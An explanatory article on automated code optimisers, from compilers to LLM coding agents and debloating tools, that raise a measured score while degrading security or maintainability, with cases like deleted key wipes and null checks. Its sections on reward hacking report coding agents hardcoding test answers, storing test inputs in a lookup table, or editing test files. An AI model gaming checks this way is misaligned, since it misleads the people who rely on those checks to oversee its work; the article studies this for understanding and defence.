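# Automated code optimisation that improves the measured metric and degrades unmeasured properties such as security and maintainability

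## What an automated code optimiser measures and what it leaves out

Code optimisation is the rewriting of a program to do the same job with fewer resources, usually less time, less memory or fewer bytes. An automated code optimiser is any process that does this without a programmer choosing each change. Its users judge the result by a number, such as running time, and by checks meant to confirm that the program still works. The program's owner usually also wants things that the number and the checks don't cover, such as resistance to attacks, code that the next programmer can read, and the continued working of features that only a few customers use. An optimiser can damage any of these while its score improves, and the damage will not appear in the results.

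*Language Models for Code Optimization* (Gong, Voskanyan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 studies, gives the example of a Python loop that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n. The optimised version computes n(n + 1)/2 instead, so its running time no longer grows in proportion to n. Both versions return 5050 for n = 100. For n = −3, which is outside the task as the survey defines it, the loop returns 0 and the formula returns 3. A programmer who tested only positive numbers would conclude that the two programs are equivalent. The difference matters only if another part of the software passes in a negative number.

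### Four kinds of optimiser and the loop they share

The oldest automatic optimiser is the compiler, which translates source code into instructions a processor can run. Most compilers also improve the code, using rules that experts wrote. For instance, they replace a call to a short function with the function's body, or remove a calculation whose result nothing uses. Other optimisers are search programs, which generate many variants of a program, or many combinations of compiler settings, and keep those that score best. Others are models trained on examples, such as pairs of slow and fast solutions to the same programming problem, which write a faster version of the code they receive.

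A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read a project, edit several files, run the tests and revise its work based on the results. In *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?*, Peng, Calvo and colleagues (2026) studied agents that submit performance changes to open-source projects as pull requests, which are proposed changes that maintainers can accept or reject.

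All four kinds follow roughly the same loop. They propose a rewrite, check that it still works, measure it, and then keep or discard it. A guide by the software firm Software Mansion describes the version for coding agents, in which the developer supplies a task description and a script that produces a number. The agent then repeats the loop, reverting any change that does not help.

*SysLLMatic* (Peng, Gupte et al., 2025) describes the steps in more detail for a system built on language models. The system first runs the program under a profiler to find the functions that take up most of the processor's time. A language model acting as adviser selects promising changes from a catalogue of 43 known optimisation patterns, and a model acting as generator writes the new code. The system then compiles the code and runs the tests. If either step fails, it discards the candidate and returns the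 error to the generator for another attempt. If both succeed, it measures quantities such as latency and energy use, and the new version becomes the starting point for the next round.

Compilers fit this pattern less well. A compiler applies a rewrite where its rules predict a benefit, usually without timing the program. It treats any rewrite that the programming language's definition permits as correct, and does not run the program's tests. This is in some respects a much stricter check than a handful of tests, but it can also fail to cover something the programmer wanted.

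### The number and the checks

An optimiser's *target metric* is the number it is told to improve. Common choices are latency (the time a program takes to respond to a request or finish a task) and the size in bytes of the file that users download or install. For running time, researchers usually report the *speedup*, which *Pattern-Driven Evaluation of LLM Code Optimization* (2026) defines as the old running time divided by the new one. A speedup of 2x means the program takes half as long.

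The *correctness gate* is the set of checks that a rewritten program must pass before its score counts. It is usually a test suite, a collection of inputs with their expected outputs. *Pattern-Driven Evaluation of LLM Code Optimization* treats a program as correct if it passes every test in the benchmark, and analyses speed only for programs that do. *Multi-level Code Optimization via Mixture of Prompts* (2026) uses the same gate, and counts a program as optimised if it passes all the tests and runs at least 10% faster than the original. That paper sets the speedup to 1 when a rewrite is no faster, so even a slowdown does not lower the program's individual score. In this literature, "correct" means only that the program gave the expected outputs for the tested inputs.

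Together, the target metric and the correctness gate form a *proxy*, a measure that stands in for what the owner wants. People rely on proxies to avoid reading and judging every change by hand. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) argue in *SpecBench* that manual review is disappearing as an option for coding agents, which write more code than any developer can review. Oversight then depends only on the test suite, which the agent is also optimising against.

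An *unmeasured property* is anything the owner wants that neither the target metric nor the gate records. *NoFunEval* (2024), a benchmark for requirements beyond working code, lists five: latency, use of resources such as memory and energy, runtime efficiency, maintainability and security. Optimisers often target the first three but seldom the other two. Of the 53 studies in the survey by Gong and colleagues, 42 optimised a single metric. Running time was a target in 24 studies, code size in five and maintainability in three, while security does not appear in the survey's table of targets. These figures cover research systems up to about 2024. They show that most of the studies would not have set out to improve maintainability or security, but they do not show that the resulting code was hard to maintain or insecure.

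Which properties go unmeasured depends on how the optimiser is set up, and its owner can make an unmeasured property a target. In *From Cosmetic to Structural* (2026), an agent restructured code under the guidance of a maintainability score called CH. The score was a reasonable choice because earlier research had linked it to the number of defects in a codebase and to how fast teams develop it. Yet the paper claims only that the agent can raise CH, not that it makes code more maintainable by every standard. A breakdown of the results also showed new coupling problems, where parts of the code depend too closely on one another. The agent was now optimising for maintainability, but only through another proxy. Goodhart's law is the general warning that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

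### A request that takes 12 milliseconds

The loop can lose a property even when its measurements are correct, as an invented example shows. A web service takes 12 milliseconds (ms) to answer a request. It spends 5 ms on a database query, 4 ms on checking that the user has permission to see the data, 2 ms on validating the input and 1 ms on writing a log entry. The owner asks an optimiser to reduce the 12 ms. The test suite sends only valid requests from users who have permission.

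One rewrite saves 4 ms by caching the query, which means storing its result for reuse, and another also saves 4 ms by deleting the permission check.

| Version | Time per request | Speedup | Test suite | A user without permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 ms | 1x | passes | gets a refusal |
| Query cached | 8 ms | 1.5x | passes | gets a refusal |
| Permission check deleted | 8 ms | 1.5x | passes | gets the data |

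The two rewrites differ only in the last column, which the optimiser cannot access. Both run in 8 ms and pass every test, so nothing in the loop favours the safe one.

The problem gets worse over several rounds because the savings from caching and from deleting safeguards add up. Caching the query and deleting the permission check cuts the request from 12 ms to 4 ms, a 3x speedup. The tests contain no invalid input, so the optimiser can also delete the input validation, which cuts the time to 2 ms. If no test reads the log, it can delete the logging too. The request then takes 1 ms, and the version with all three safeguards removed gets the best score, a 12x speedup.

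Real optimisers differ in how close they would come to this. A compiler would keep the permission check, because deleting it would change which users receive data, and the language definition does not allow that. A coding agent may well recognise what the check is for and keep it, but that restraint would come from the model's training or instructions, not from the score. The owner could also close this gap with a test that sends a request from a user without permission and checks that it is refused, but only if somebody thinks of the property first.

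Peng and colleagues note in their account of performance trade-offs that caching can save time by using more memory, which a latency figure does not include. The cached version may also return data that has since changed. The owner would probably accept both drawbacks, but would do so without having seen them.

The same thing happens when the target is payload size, the amount of data a program sends over a network. Suppose a web page sends each visitor a 120-kilobyte script, of which 30 kilobytes are a second copy of a library and another 30 kilobytes make the page work in older browsers. Removing either part cuts the script to 90 kilobytes, and the tests, which run in one current browser, pass in both cases.

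### Three ways for a better score to mislead

The deleted permission check is an example of a *hidden cost*: a real gain on the target metric, paid for with an unmeasured property.

A rewrite *overfits to the tests* when it is correct or fast on the tested inputs but wrong or slow on others. Zhao and colleagues asked agents to build software from scratch, and in an extreme case, one agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line lookup table that stored the test inputs. To catch overfitting, they use *held-out tests*, which the agent never sees. In their database task, the visible tests try each type of query separately and the held-out tests combine them. A program that does well on the visible tests but badly on the held-out ones has overfitted.

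A *false measurement* is a score that rises because the optimiser altered or evaded the measurement, although the code did not improve. *EvilGenie* (2025) is a benchmark that makes cheating easy in order to see which agents will do it. An agent can overfit to the tests by writing the expected answers directly into its program, or it can produce a false measurement by editing the files that contain the tests.

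A hidden cost is the hardest of the three to notice because the reported improvement is real. Timing the program again with untouched instruments exposes a false measurement, since the gain disappears. If the problem is overfitting, the program fails or slows down on new inputs of the ordinary kind. Neither test reveals the deleted permission check, because the program still takes 8 ms and a thousand new requests from permitted users all receive the right answer. The loss is found only if someone examines the particular property that is missing, and the results don't indicate which property that might be.

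The boundary between overfitting and the degradation of unmeasured properties is not sharp. If a rewritten program mishandles a request from a user without permission, it fails on an input that the tests left out, as an overfitted program does. In practice, the two differ in whether ordinary use reveals the problem. An overfitted program fails its ordinary users, who are likely to complain. When an unmeasured property has degraded, those users get a faster program, and the problem goes unnoticed until an attacker or an unusual customer triggers it or someone has to change the code.

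### Other names for the same events

"Optimization misalignment" has no settled definition, and authors describe the same events as reward hacking, specification gaming or side effects. These terms come from research on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces "reward hacking" and "side effects" to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues on concrete problems in AI safety, and cites Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 catalogue of "specification gaming".

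*Reward hacking* broadly means raising the score without doing the intended task. Overfitting to the tests and false measurement both fall under it, but authors draw its limits differently:

- *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) keeps "reward hacking" for what a model learns to exploit during training, and uses "specification gaming" for similar behaviour once the model is in use.
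- Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes, separate systems that satisfy the letter of a flawed objective from systems that break out of the constraints their designers intended.
- Zhao and colleagues treat the whole difference between an agent's scores on visible and held-out tests as reward hacking. Their measure therefore includes agents that cheated and agents that simply failed to make the parts of a large program work together.

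None of these terms fits well when an optimiser harms a property that its metric leaves out. An optimiser that deletes a permission check has met its stated goal, since the request really is faster. The abstract of *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* uses a definition broad enough to cover some of these cases: the agent improves an easily measured proxy without improving the true objective, or while harming it. "Side effects" is perhaps the closest of the older terms, because it does not imply that the system cheated.

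The security problem also has an official name, "Insecure Automated Optimizations". This is entry *CWE-1038* in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public list of the types of flaw that make software and hardware vulnerable, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. The entry dates from 2018 and covers products whose automatic code optimisation has side effects that may violate a security assumption. It does not cover maintainability or lost features. One of its parent categories, "Improper Interaction Between Multiple Correctly-Behaving Entities", fits the 12 ms example well because the tests ran properly, the timer was accurate, and the optimiser did reduce the number.

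## Compilers that remove security code

A correct compiler produces a program with the same observable behaviour as the source program for every valid input, including untested ones. In C, the language most of this research concerns, observable behaviour is roughly what the program reads and writes, such as the text it prints, the files it changes and the data it sends over a network. The compiler may reorder, merge or delete calculations between those events, provided that the same inputs still lead to the same outputs.

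Some security measures have no effect on a program's outputs, so this guarantee does not protect them. D'Silva, Payer and Song named this problem in their 2015 paper, *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization*. The gap arises when an optimisation that is formally sound and correctly implemented still breaks a security guarantee in the source code. Programmers already knew that this could happen. The paper showed that several standard optimisations with published proofs of correctness can cause it, and explained why the proofs did not rule this out.

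A correctness proof compares the original and optimised programs on a chosen set of observations, such as the values that a function receives and returns. It also assumes an idealised machine, on which a function's local variables cease to exist when the function returns and execution time is ignored. On a real processor, the bytes of those variables stay in memory and instructions take time to run. An attacker who can read those bytes or measure that time may be able to tell apart two programs that are equivalent under the proof.

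D'Silva and colleagues describe three classes of violation:

- **Persistent state:** secret data stay in memory longer than the programmer intended.
- **Undefined behaviour:** the compiler deletes a security check that matters only in situations for which the language sets no rules.
- **Side channels:** the running time, or some other physical trace of the computation, reveals a secret.

### Wiping a key from memory

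A careful program overwrites a secret key after using it, because data remain in memory until something else replaces them. This function tries to do so:

```c
void sign_message(void) {
    char key[32];
    read_key(key);                /* 1. load the secret key */
    sign_with(key);               /* 2. use it */
    memset(key, 0, sizeof key);   /* 3. overwrite it with zeros */
}
```

The array `key` is a local variable, so under the rules of C it exists only until the function returns. Step 3 fills it with zeros, but the function then ends, so the compiler finds no later statement that reads them. A write that nothing reads is a *dead store*, and the compiler deletes step 3 through an optimisation called *dead-store elimination*. It does this by rule, without the trial and scoring that a search program or an AI model would use. The function produces the same signature and runs slightly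 faster, but the key is still in memory.

An attacker needs a second weakness to read the leftover key. The software company Red Hat mentions core dumps, copies of a program's memory that the system saves, often after a crash. The wipe was meant to limit the damage from such exposure. GCC, a widely used compiler, removes dead stores by default whenever optimisation is on.

Other optimisations can keep a secret in memory longer. Inlining copies a function's body into the function that calls it. This can move a password from a small, audited function into the variables of a larger, unaudited one, where it stays until the larger function returns. Code motion changes the order of operations. D'Silva and colleagues give the example of a program that loads a secret only if it is running with the right privileges. The optimised version loads the secret first and clears it if the privileges are missing,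 because that order is faster in the common case.

It is hard to check afterwards whether an optimisation has caused a leak of this kind. Deng and Namjoshi (2016) proved that a tool can check the correctness of dead-store removal in polynomial time, so the work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the program. But whether the removal has introduced a new leak is undecidable in general, which means no algorithm can answer the question for every program. They propose a modified optimisation that removes dead stores without introducing leaks, though it relies on an approximation and may keep some stores that it could safely have removed. They also proved that several other compiler transformations introduce no new leaks if they are correct.

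### A null check that came too late

The key wipe had no effect on the program's output, but a compiler can also delete a check that does affect it, if the check matters only after *undefined behaviour*. This is the result of an operation for which the C standard sets no rules, such as dividing by zero or reading memory through a null pointer (a pointer holds a memory address, and a null pointer refers to no valid object). Programmers must avoid these operations, and the compiler may assume that they have.

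In 2009 this assumption created a vulnerability in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The fault was in the TUN driver, which provides a virtual network device for uses such as private networks. Slightly shortened, the code read:

```c
struct sock *sk = tun->sk;   /* 1. read a field through the pointer tun */
if (!tun)                    /* 2. is tun null? */
    return POLLERR;          /* 3. if so, stop with an error */
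```

Line 1 reads memory through `tun`. If `tun` were null, that read would be undefined behaviour, so GCC may assume that `tun` is not null. Nothing changes `tun` before line 2, so GCC treats the test there as always false and deletes lines 2 and 3.

In most programs this would make little difference, because reading through a null pointer crashes the program at line 1. In the kernel, however, address zero can be valid. According to Red Hat, the default module of SELinux, a Linux security system, allowed programs to place their own memory at that address. The read in line 1 would then succeed. The unoptimised code would have reached the check and stopped with an error, but the optimised code carried on with data the attacker controlled, which could let the attacker gain higher privileges on the machine. A developer had put the lines in the wrong order by mistake when adding line 1 in a patch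 to defend against hostile programs that tied up large amounts of kernel memory.

Compilers remove other checks by the same reasoning. *Silent Bugs Matter* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of `if (x + 10 < x)`, which programmers write to detect a signed integer that has grown too large and wrapped around to a negative value. Signed overflow is undefined in C, so the compiler may treat the condition as always false and remove the test.

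Compilers can also move an operation ahead of the check that guards it. The database PostgreSQL tested whether a divisor was zero and, if so, called an error function that never returned. The source code did not mark the function as non-returning, so on some processors GCC treated the division as certain to run and moved it ahead of the test.

Compiler writers reply that code relying on undefined behaviour never had a guaranteed meaning, so optimising it breaks no guarantee. D'Silva and colleagues cite a bug report in which a GCC developer stressed that the compiler tries to preserve only what the ISO standard for C specifies. That description is accurate, and the approach has a practical justification, since assuming that undefined behaviour never occurs helps compilers produce faster code. The TUN developer could have avoided the fault by checking the pointer before using it.

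It may be unreasonable to expect programmers to keep to these rules. The C standard lists more than 200 kinds of undefined behaviour, and Xu and colleagues estimate that about 180 could lead compilers to introduce security bugs. They surveyed 62 people, including professional C programmers, researchers and graduate students. About 90% knew of undefined behaviour, 48% knew that compilers assume it never happens, and 42% knew that this assumption can introduce security bugs. Respondents rated responsibility for such bugs at an average of 5.81 on a scale from 1 (entirely the programmer's) to 9 (entirely the compiler's). The sample was small and some participants recruited others, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

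The reply about undefined behaviour also does not apply to the key wipe, because every statement in that function has a defined meaning in C. Compiler writers can answer only that the standard sets no requirement for the contents of memory after a function returns. The standard also sets no requirement for execution time.

### Code that should always take the same time

A timing attack recovers a secret by measuring how long a program takes to process it. Cryptographic programmers defend against this with *constant-time* code, which executes the same instructions and accesses the same memory addresses whatever the value of the secret. Suppose a function must return `x` if a secret bit is 1 and `y` if it is 0. An ordinary `if` statement would execute different instructions in the two cases, so the programmer uses arithmetic instead:

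```c
uint32_t choose(uint32_t x, uint32_t y, uint32_t bit) {
    uint32_t mask = 0 - bit;           /* all ones if bit is 1, all zeros if 0 */
    return (x & mask) | (y & ~mask);
}
```

In a four-bit example, x is 1100 and y is 0101. If the secret bit is 1, the mask is 1111, so `x & mask` gives 1100, `y & ~mask` gives 0000, and combining them returns 1100, which is x. If the secret bit is 0, the mask is 0000, and the same operations in the source code return 0101, which is y.

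An optimising compiler can work out that this arithmetic amounts to a choice between two values. Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad*, traced the process in LLVM, the framework on which the Clang compiler runs. An optimisation step called InstCombine replaces the mask arithmetic with a single "select" instruction in the compiler's internal version of the program. A later stage translates "select" into instructions for the particular processor. On some processors the result is a branch, as though the programmer had written:

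```c
if (bit) return x; else return y;
```

The function still returns the right value for every input, but its timing can now depend on the secret bit. Some processors have a conditional-move instruction that makes the choice without a branch, but this doesn't always keep the bit secret. For the cryptographic library BearSSL, LLVM generated code that used a conditional move to choose a memory address and then loaded the value from it, so an attacker who can observe which address the program reads learns the secret condition.

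To find out how often this happens, Schneider and colleagues tested eight cryptographic libraries that aim to resist such attacks: HACL\*, Libsodium, Botan, BearSSL, BoringSSL, OpenSSL, WolfSSL and MbedTLS. They compiled them for six processor architectures (x86-64, x86-i386, armv7, aarch64, RISC-V and MIPS-32), using nine versions of GCC and 14 of LLVM. They also varied the optimisation level, which runs from -O0 (no optimisation) to -O3 and beyond, with separate levels for small file size. They planned 6,608 binaries (the files of machine instructions that a compiler produces), and 5,716 compiled successfully.

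Their tool ran each algorithm in an emulator with different secret keys and held all other sources of variation fixed, so any difference between runs had to come from the key. It recorded every branch and memory address and compared eight such records per experiment. The researchers then used a handmade list to filter out leaks already present in the source code.

At least one secret-dependent branch appeared in 429 binaries (7.5%), and at least one secret-dependent memory access appeared in 368 (6.4%). Five of the eight libraries had problems: HACL\*, Botan, BearSSL, BoringSSL and, with only two reported issues, Libsodium. HACL\* was affected even though its developers had formally verified that the source code was free of such leaks. The total of 13,341 issues overstates the problem because many are repeats. In Botan's code for one algorithm on MIPS, for example, the same few issues appeared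 more than 100 times in every experiment.

These figures show that compilers undo constant-time code in widely used libraries, but the study did not assess how many of the cases an attacker could exploit. The common architectures x86-64 and aarch64 had fewer affected binaries than MIPS, RISC-V and x86-i386. The tool can miss violations because it examines only a few runs of each program.

Some of the violations did not make the program faster. In Botan, LLVM inserted a branch on RISC-V that skips an XOR, a very fast bitwise operation, when the XOR would change nothing. Schneider and colleagues think the branch is slower than doing the XOR. Cases with no gain in speed are not examples of a compiler trading security for speed.

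Optimisation can also make code more secure. Daniel, Bardin and Rezk (2022), in *Binsec/Rel*, checked small cryptographic functions under 4,148 combinations of program, compiler, setting and processor. Clang was more likely to break constant timing as the optimisation level rose. GCC's optimisations tended to preserve it, and at -O3 they did so in every constant-time example. GCC sometimes produced a secure binary from insecure source code, because its "if-conversion" turns branches into instructions that need no jump, which can remove a timing leak as a by-product of making the program faster. With optimisation off, GCC introduced timing violations into sorting functions that were secure in the source.

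Schneider and colleagues found that GCC, despite its good record, added secret-dependent behaviour to Botan's 128-bit addition at every optimisation level on MIPS and x86-i386. The two studies differ on whether newer compilers are worse. Schneider and colleagues found fewer problems with older versions and a jump in problems from LLVM 12, which began to simplify mask arithmetic more aggressively. Daniel and colleagues found one sorting function that an older Clang broke and a newer one did not. Daniel and colleagues tested much smaller programs, so Schneider and colleagues' study is probably the better guide to whole libraries, but neither study supports a simple rule about which compiler or setting is safe.

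### What collections of bug reports contain

Xu and colleagues searched more widely than the timing studies, which looked for one kind of fault in one kind of software. They searched the public bug trackers of GCC and LLVM and the change history of the Linux kernel, using keywords and report categories to narrow more than a million entries to 4,827. They spent about 1,500 person-hours examining these by hand, and kept only cases in which the compiler had followed the language specification, the unoptimised program had no security problem and the optimised one did. They found 122 such bugs, of 48 types.

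| What the compiler did | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Deleted security-related code | 60 |
| Introduced insecure instructions | 25 |
| Let sensitive data outlast or leave their intended place | 21 |
| Reordered code whose order mattered for security | 10 |
| Broke a timing guarantee | 5 |
| Exposed data through the processor's speculative execution | 1 |

The most common consequence was a crash, in 49% of cases. Another 20.5% made the system hang, 20.5% leaked information, and the remaining 9.8% let an attacker bypass a security check. Much of the research concerns leaks of keys and other secrets, but these are a minority in this collection. They are probably under-reported, since a key left in memory, unlike a crash, produces no symptom. The 122 bugs don't show how common the problem is, because the researchers chose reports by looking for signs of it.

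A more recent collection, *CISB-Bench* (Pradhan, Saini and colleagues, 2026), shows how uncertain such classifications can be. It contains 429 short C programs taken from GCC and LLVM bug reports (CISB stands for "compiler-introduced security bug"). The researchers started with 35,711 reports and kept 2,036 for which they could assemble a complete program and its compiled forms. They screened these separately with a keyword score and a language model, and included the 429 programs that both methods selected.

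A program counted as a security bug if the compiler's action caused or enabled the failure and changed the program's behaviour or a protection that the programmer had requested, and if that change mattered for security. Two reviewers agreed on 369 of the 429 programs (86%), and a third researcher settled the rest. They classified 280 programs as security bugs and 149 as similar but not qualifying. In 86 of those 149, the compiler's change was equivalent or harmless.

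The largest groups among the 280 concerned memory safety (44), data integrity (41) and the compiler's reasoning about which pointers refer to the same object (40). Only eight concerned the handling of sensitive data, the category closest to the missing key wipe. The total is hard to compare with the earlier count because Pradhan and colleagues also include cases in which the compiler itself was at fault, such as an error that left out a bounds check the programmer had explicitly requested. They also warn that their dataset cannot be used to estimate how common these bugs are.

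### Keeping the security code in the program

The simplest way to stop a compiler from deleting a memory wipe is to use a function that it is not allowed to remove. Microsoft's libraries provide `SecureZeroMemory`, the Linux kernel has `memzero_explicit`, and other systems offer `explicit_bzero` or `memset_s`. Daniel and colleagues compiled 17 wiping functions with ten compilers at several optimisation levels, producing 1,156 binaries. Wipes that used dedicated functions such as `explicit_bzero` and `memset_s` remained in every setup they tested.

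Home-made methods were less reliable. Many use the C keyword `volatile`, which tells the compiler not to optimise away accesses to a variable, but programmers can easily apply it to the pointer instead of the data by mistake. One variant led GCC to save extra copies of register contents in memory, which wiping the original buffer might not erase. Even dedicated functions may need maintenance. Kernel developers introduced `memzero_explicit` to stop GCC from deleting a wipe, then had to fix it twice, once for a new GCC optimisation and once for Clang.

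Compiler flags can switch off particular optimisations. Since the TUN fault, Linux has used the GCC flag `-fno-delete-null-pointer-checks` to keep null checks in place. Xu and colleagues tested broader settings on the bugs they could reproduce, and measured the extra running time on a standard benchmark suite.

| Setting | Bugs prevented or caught, GCC | Bugs prevented or caught, Clang | Extra running time, GCC | Extra running time, Clang |
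|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full optimisation (-O3) | 9.7% | 16.0% | baseline | baseline |
| Selected optimisations restricted or off | 61.3% | 48.0% | 23.8% | 8.1% |
| No optimisation (-O0) | 67.7% | 80.0% | 211.4% | 170.0% |

The few bugs caught at -O3 come mostly from compiler warnings. Turning optimisation off makes programs compiled with GCC take about three times as long to run, and a third of the bugs remain. The selected flags offer a better trade-off, though they still miss about 40% to 50% of the cases. A flag's effect can also change between compiler releases. Linux developers once used a setting to stop GCC from ending a comparison of secret data at the first mismatch, which can leak information about the data. They later replaced the setting because a new optimisation at that level could have brought the leak back.

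*Secure Optimization Through Opaque Observations* (Vu, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that leaves optimisation on but keeps the compiler from using certain facts. For the key wipe, the programmer adds an artificial read of the buffer after `memset` and connects its result to an operation that the compiler must treat as output. Because the zeros are now read, writing them is no longer a dead store. For the constant-time choice, the programmer passes the mask through an *opaque* operation, which returns its input unchanged but which the compiler cannot analyse. The compiler can no longer connect the mask with the secret bit, so it cannot deduce that a branch could replace the arithmetic.

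The method failed on one version of the constant-time choice, which multiplied `x` by the secret bit. The compiler could still infer from the variable's type that the bit was 0 or 1, and therefore that the product was 0 or `x`, so it generated a branch. A small change to the formula fixed that case, but Vu and colleagues acknowledge that hiding data cannot in general stop a compiler from adding branches.

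Programmers can avoid the optimiser by writing critical functions in assembly language, which compilers generally leave unchanged. OpenSSL does this for some of its code. This helps security but makes the code harder to maintain, because it is harder to read and programmers have to write and check a separate version for each processor. Researchers have also built compilers that are guaranteed to preserve constant timing, but Schneider and colleagues report that these are slower than mainstream compilers and support fewer processors.

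No remedy in the source code is complete, so the remaining option is to examine the compiled binary. The tool Binsec/Rel does this by *symbolic execution*, which follows a program using symbols instead of actual input values. It models two runs at once, with the same public inputs and different secrets, and uses a mathematical solver to check whether any branch or memory address could differ between them. If none can differ on any path, the program is constant-time for inputs of that size. If one can, the tool gives example inputs that expose the leak.

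Daniel and colleagues used it to verify 296 cryptographic binaries, each in at most 20 minutes. It also found the faults in all 42 binaries from earlier studies of known bugs, along with three violations that previous checks had missed. One was in a function that researchers had inspected by hand. The other two were in sorting functions that another tool had approved at an earlier stage of compilation, before Clang's final steps introduced the leak.

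Binsec/Rel handles only x86 and ARM processors, and each of its proofs applies only to the binary examined. The emulator that Schneider and colleagues built covers more processors but cannot prove that a binary has no leaks. Most users of open-source libraries receive source code or a package that someone else compiled, possibly with a compiler the developers never tried. Schneider and colleagues therefore recommend that each release of a cryptographic library list the processors, operating systems, compilers and flags its developers tested it with.

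## Making programs and payloads smaller

A compiler may delete only what the language's rules allow. A *debloating* tool also removes working features that its user doesn't need. Its target metric is size, measured in bytes, lines or statements.

Most programs contain a lot of code that could be removed. Quach, Prakash and Yan (2018) found in *Debloating Software through Piece-Wise Compilation and Loading* that 2,016 programs on the Ubuntu desktop used on average only 5% of libc, the standard library of C functions. A tool can find unreachable library functions by tracing which functions call which, and delete them with little risk. Features are harder to remove safely because some that most people never use, such as support for an obsolete image format, are essential to a few. Somebody therefore has to tell the tool what to keep, usually by supplying tests.

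Researchers promote debloating as a security measure as well as a way to save space, because attackers cannot exploit code that has been removed. *SoK* (Alhanahnah, Boshmaf and Gehani, 2024), a survey of the field, describes the aims of debloating as reducing security risks and improving performance. But the removed code may include the checks that kept attackers out.

### Deleting code until a test fails

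*Effective Program Debloating via Reinforcement Learning* (Heo, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool called Chisel. The user writes a script that compiles a candidate program, runs it on test inputs and returns pass or fail. For tar, which packs files into archives, the script contained 14 tests of the eight options the researchers wanted to keep. It also tested the unwanted options, but for those the program only had to avoid crashing.

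The tool then shrinks the program by *delta debugging*. It divides the code into parts and tests each part alone, then tests the program with each part removed in turn. If a smaller version passes, the tool continues from that version. If none passes, it cuts the parts in half and tries again.

Heo and colleagues illustrate this with a program of eight functions, f1 to f7 and main, in which main calls only f1. Neither half of the program passes the test, because f1 and main are in different halves, and no quarter passes either. The tool then removes f3 and f4 together, then f5 and f6, and finally f2 and f7 one at a time. After 16 test runs, only f1 and main remain.

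Finding the smallest program that passes the tests is impractical in general because the problem is NP-complete. Delta debugging instead produces a *1-minimal* program, in which deleting any single remaining element would make a test fail. The tool therefore has to delete any untested safeguard, because a program that would still pass the tests without it is not yet 1-minimal.

Many candidates fail, and each failure uses up a compilation and a test run. To reduce this waste, Chisel records which parts each candidate contained and whether it passed, and trains a decision tree, a simple statistical model, to predict which candidates will pass. It then starts with the most likely ones, which cuts the eight-function example from 16 runs to 10. Chisel finished all ten Unix utilities in the study within 12 hours, while one older tool ran out of time on six of them and another on two. The model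 speeds up the search without changing the criteria for passing.

### A length check that no test triggers

An invented example shows how a safeguard disappears. This function greets a user by name:

```c
void greet(const char *name) {
    char buf[16];                     /* room for 16 bytes */
    if (strlen(name) > 15) {          /* is the name too long? */
        puts("Name too long");
        return;
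    }
    strcpy(buf, name);                /* copy the name */
    printf("Hello, %s\n", buf);
}
```

The user supplies two tests, the names "Ada" and "Grace", with the greetings that the program should print. The tool tries one deletion after another:

| Code deleted | Greetings for "Ada" and "Grace" | Tool's decision |
|---|---|---|
| The `strcpy` line | wrong | restore the line |
| The `printf` line | missing | restore the line |
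| The length check, its message and its `return` | correct | keep the deletion |

The function has lost three of its six statements and still passes both tests. An attacker can now overwrite the memory next to the buffer by entering a 40-character name. The name takes up 41 bytes, including the zero byte that ends a C string, and the last 25 fall outside the buffer. In the original program, the same name produced an error message.

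A third test with a 40-character name would have preserved the check. Chisel's guide to writing test scripts advises users to include any corner cases they know of.

### What Chisel removed from real programs

Heo and colleagues had the same problem with grep, which searches text for patterns. The original program enlarges a buffer when it fills up. All the tests were too small to fill it, so Chisel deleted the code that enlarged it. They then ran a *fuzzer*, a program that generates random inputs. Within 10 minutes it found inputs that crashed grep and others that crashed the compression program bzip2. They added these inputs to the test scripts and ran Chisel again. The fuzzer then ran for three days without finding another crash.

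The result for tar is more mixed. Chisel reduced it from 13,227 statements to 538. The original had a function that removed "../" from file names in an archive, because an archive can use those characters to write files outside the folder where the user is unpacking it. A flaw in the function let a malicious archive overwrite other files, including the system's password file. Chisel deleted both this protection and the ability to overwrite existing files, since no test of a wanted feature needed either. This stopped the known attack, and Heo and colleagues count it as a vulnerability removed. However, an archive can now create new files outside the chosen folder. The reduced tar also stops without an error message when an archive has an invalid header.

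Heo and colleagues report that Chisel removed the known vulnerability from six of the ten utilities. When Qian, Hu and colleagues (2019) retested the reduced programs for *RAZOR*, only three of the ten passed every test, and 29 of the 272 tests failed. The reduced bzip2 decompressed files even when the user asked for a different operation, gzip looped endlessly, and grep found matches without printing them. The date utility crashed because Chisel had deleted a check for missing values.

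The scripts that decided whether a candidate passed missed some of these faults. According to Qian and colleagues, the scripts counted a timeout as a success and discarded the program's output, so they could not detect an endless loop or a missing result. Chisel also deleted two security fixes from bzip2 and one from grep, which brought back three vulnerabilities.

Qian and colleagues were presenting a rival tool, but they used source code and benchmarks supplied by the Chisel team, and the faults they list are specific enough for others to check. Chisel's developers state on their website that the tool avoids introducing new errors or vulnerabilities, and that its output is correct "with respect to the given specification". That guarantee does not cover anything the script doesn't check.

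### Keeping code that the tests missed

Qian and colleagues designed Razor to allow for incomplete tests. It records which instructions in a compiled binary run during the tests, then keeps some extra code that probably serves the same features. One setting keeps untested paths that call no functions. A broader setting also keeps untested paths that call library functions the tests have used.

The researchers tried this on the Firefox browser and on FoxitReader, a PDF viewer. They debloated Firefox using 25 popular websites and tested it on 25 others. They debloated FoxitReader using 15 PDF files and tested it on 40 others.

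| Untested code kept | Firefox: failed sites (of 25) | Firefox: code removed | FoxitReader: failed files (of 40) | FoxitReader: code removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 67.6% | 39 | 89.8% |
| Paths without function calls | 2 | 63.1% | 5 | 89.4% |
| Also paths calling library functions already used | 0 | 60.1% | 0 | 87.0% |

Keeping a little more code prevented every failure in this test. When the researchers split the 50 websites differently, one or two of the unseen sites failed in 14 of 20 trials. In those cases Firefox closed with a warning, so the user would know that something was missing. On the ten utilities, Razor removed four known vulnerabilities and brought none back, while Chisel removed six in the same test.

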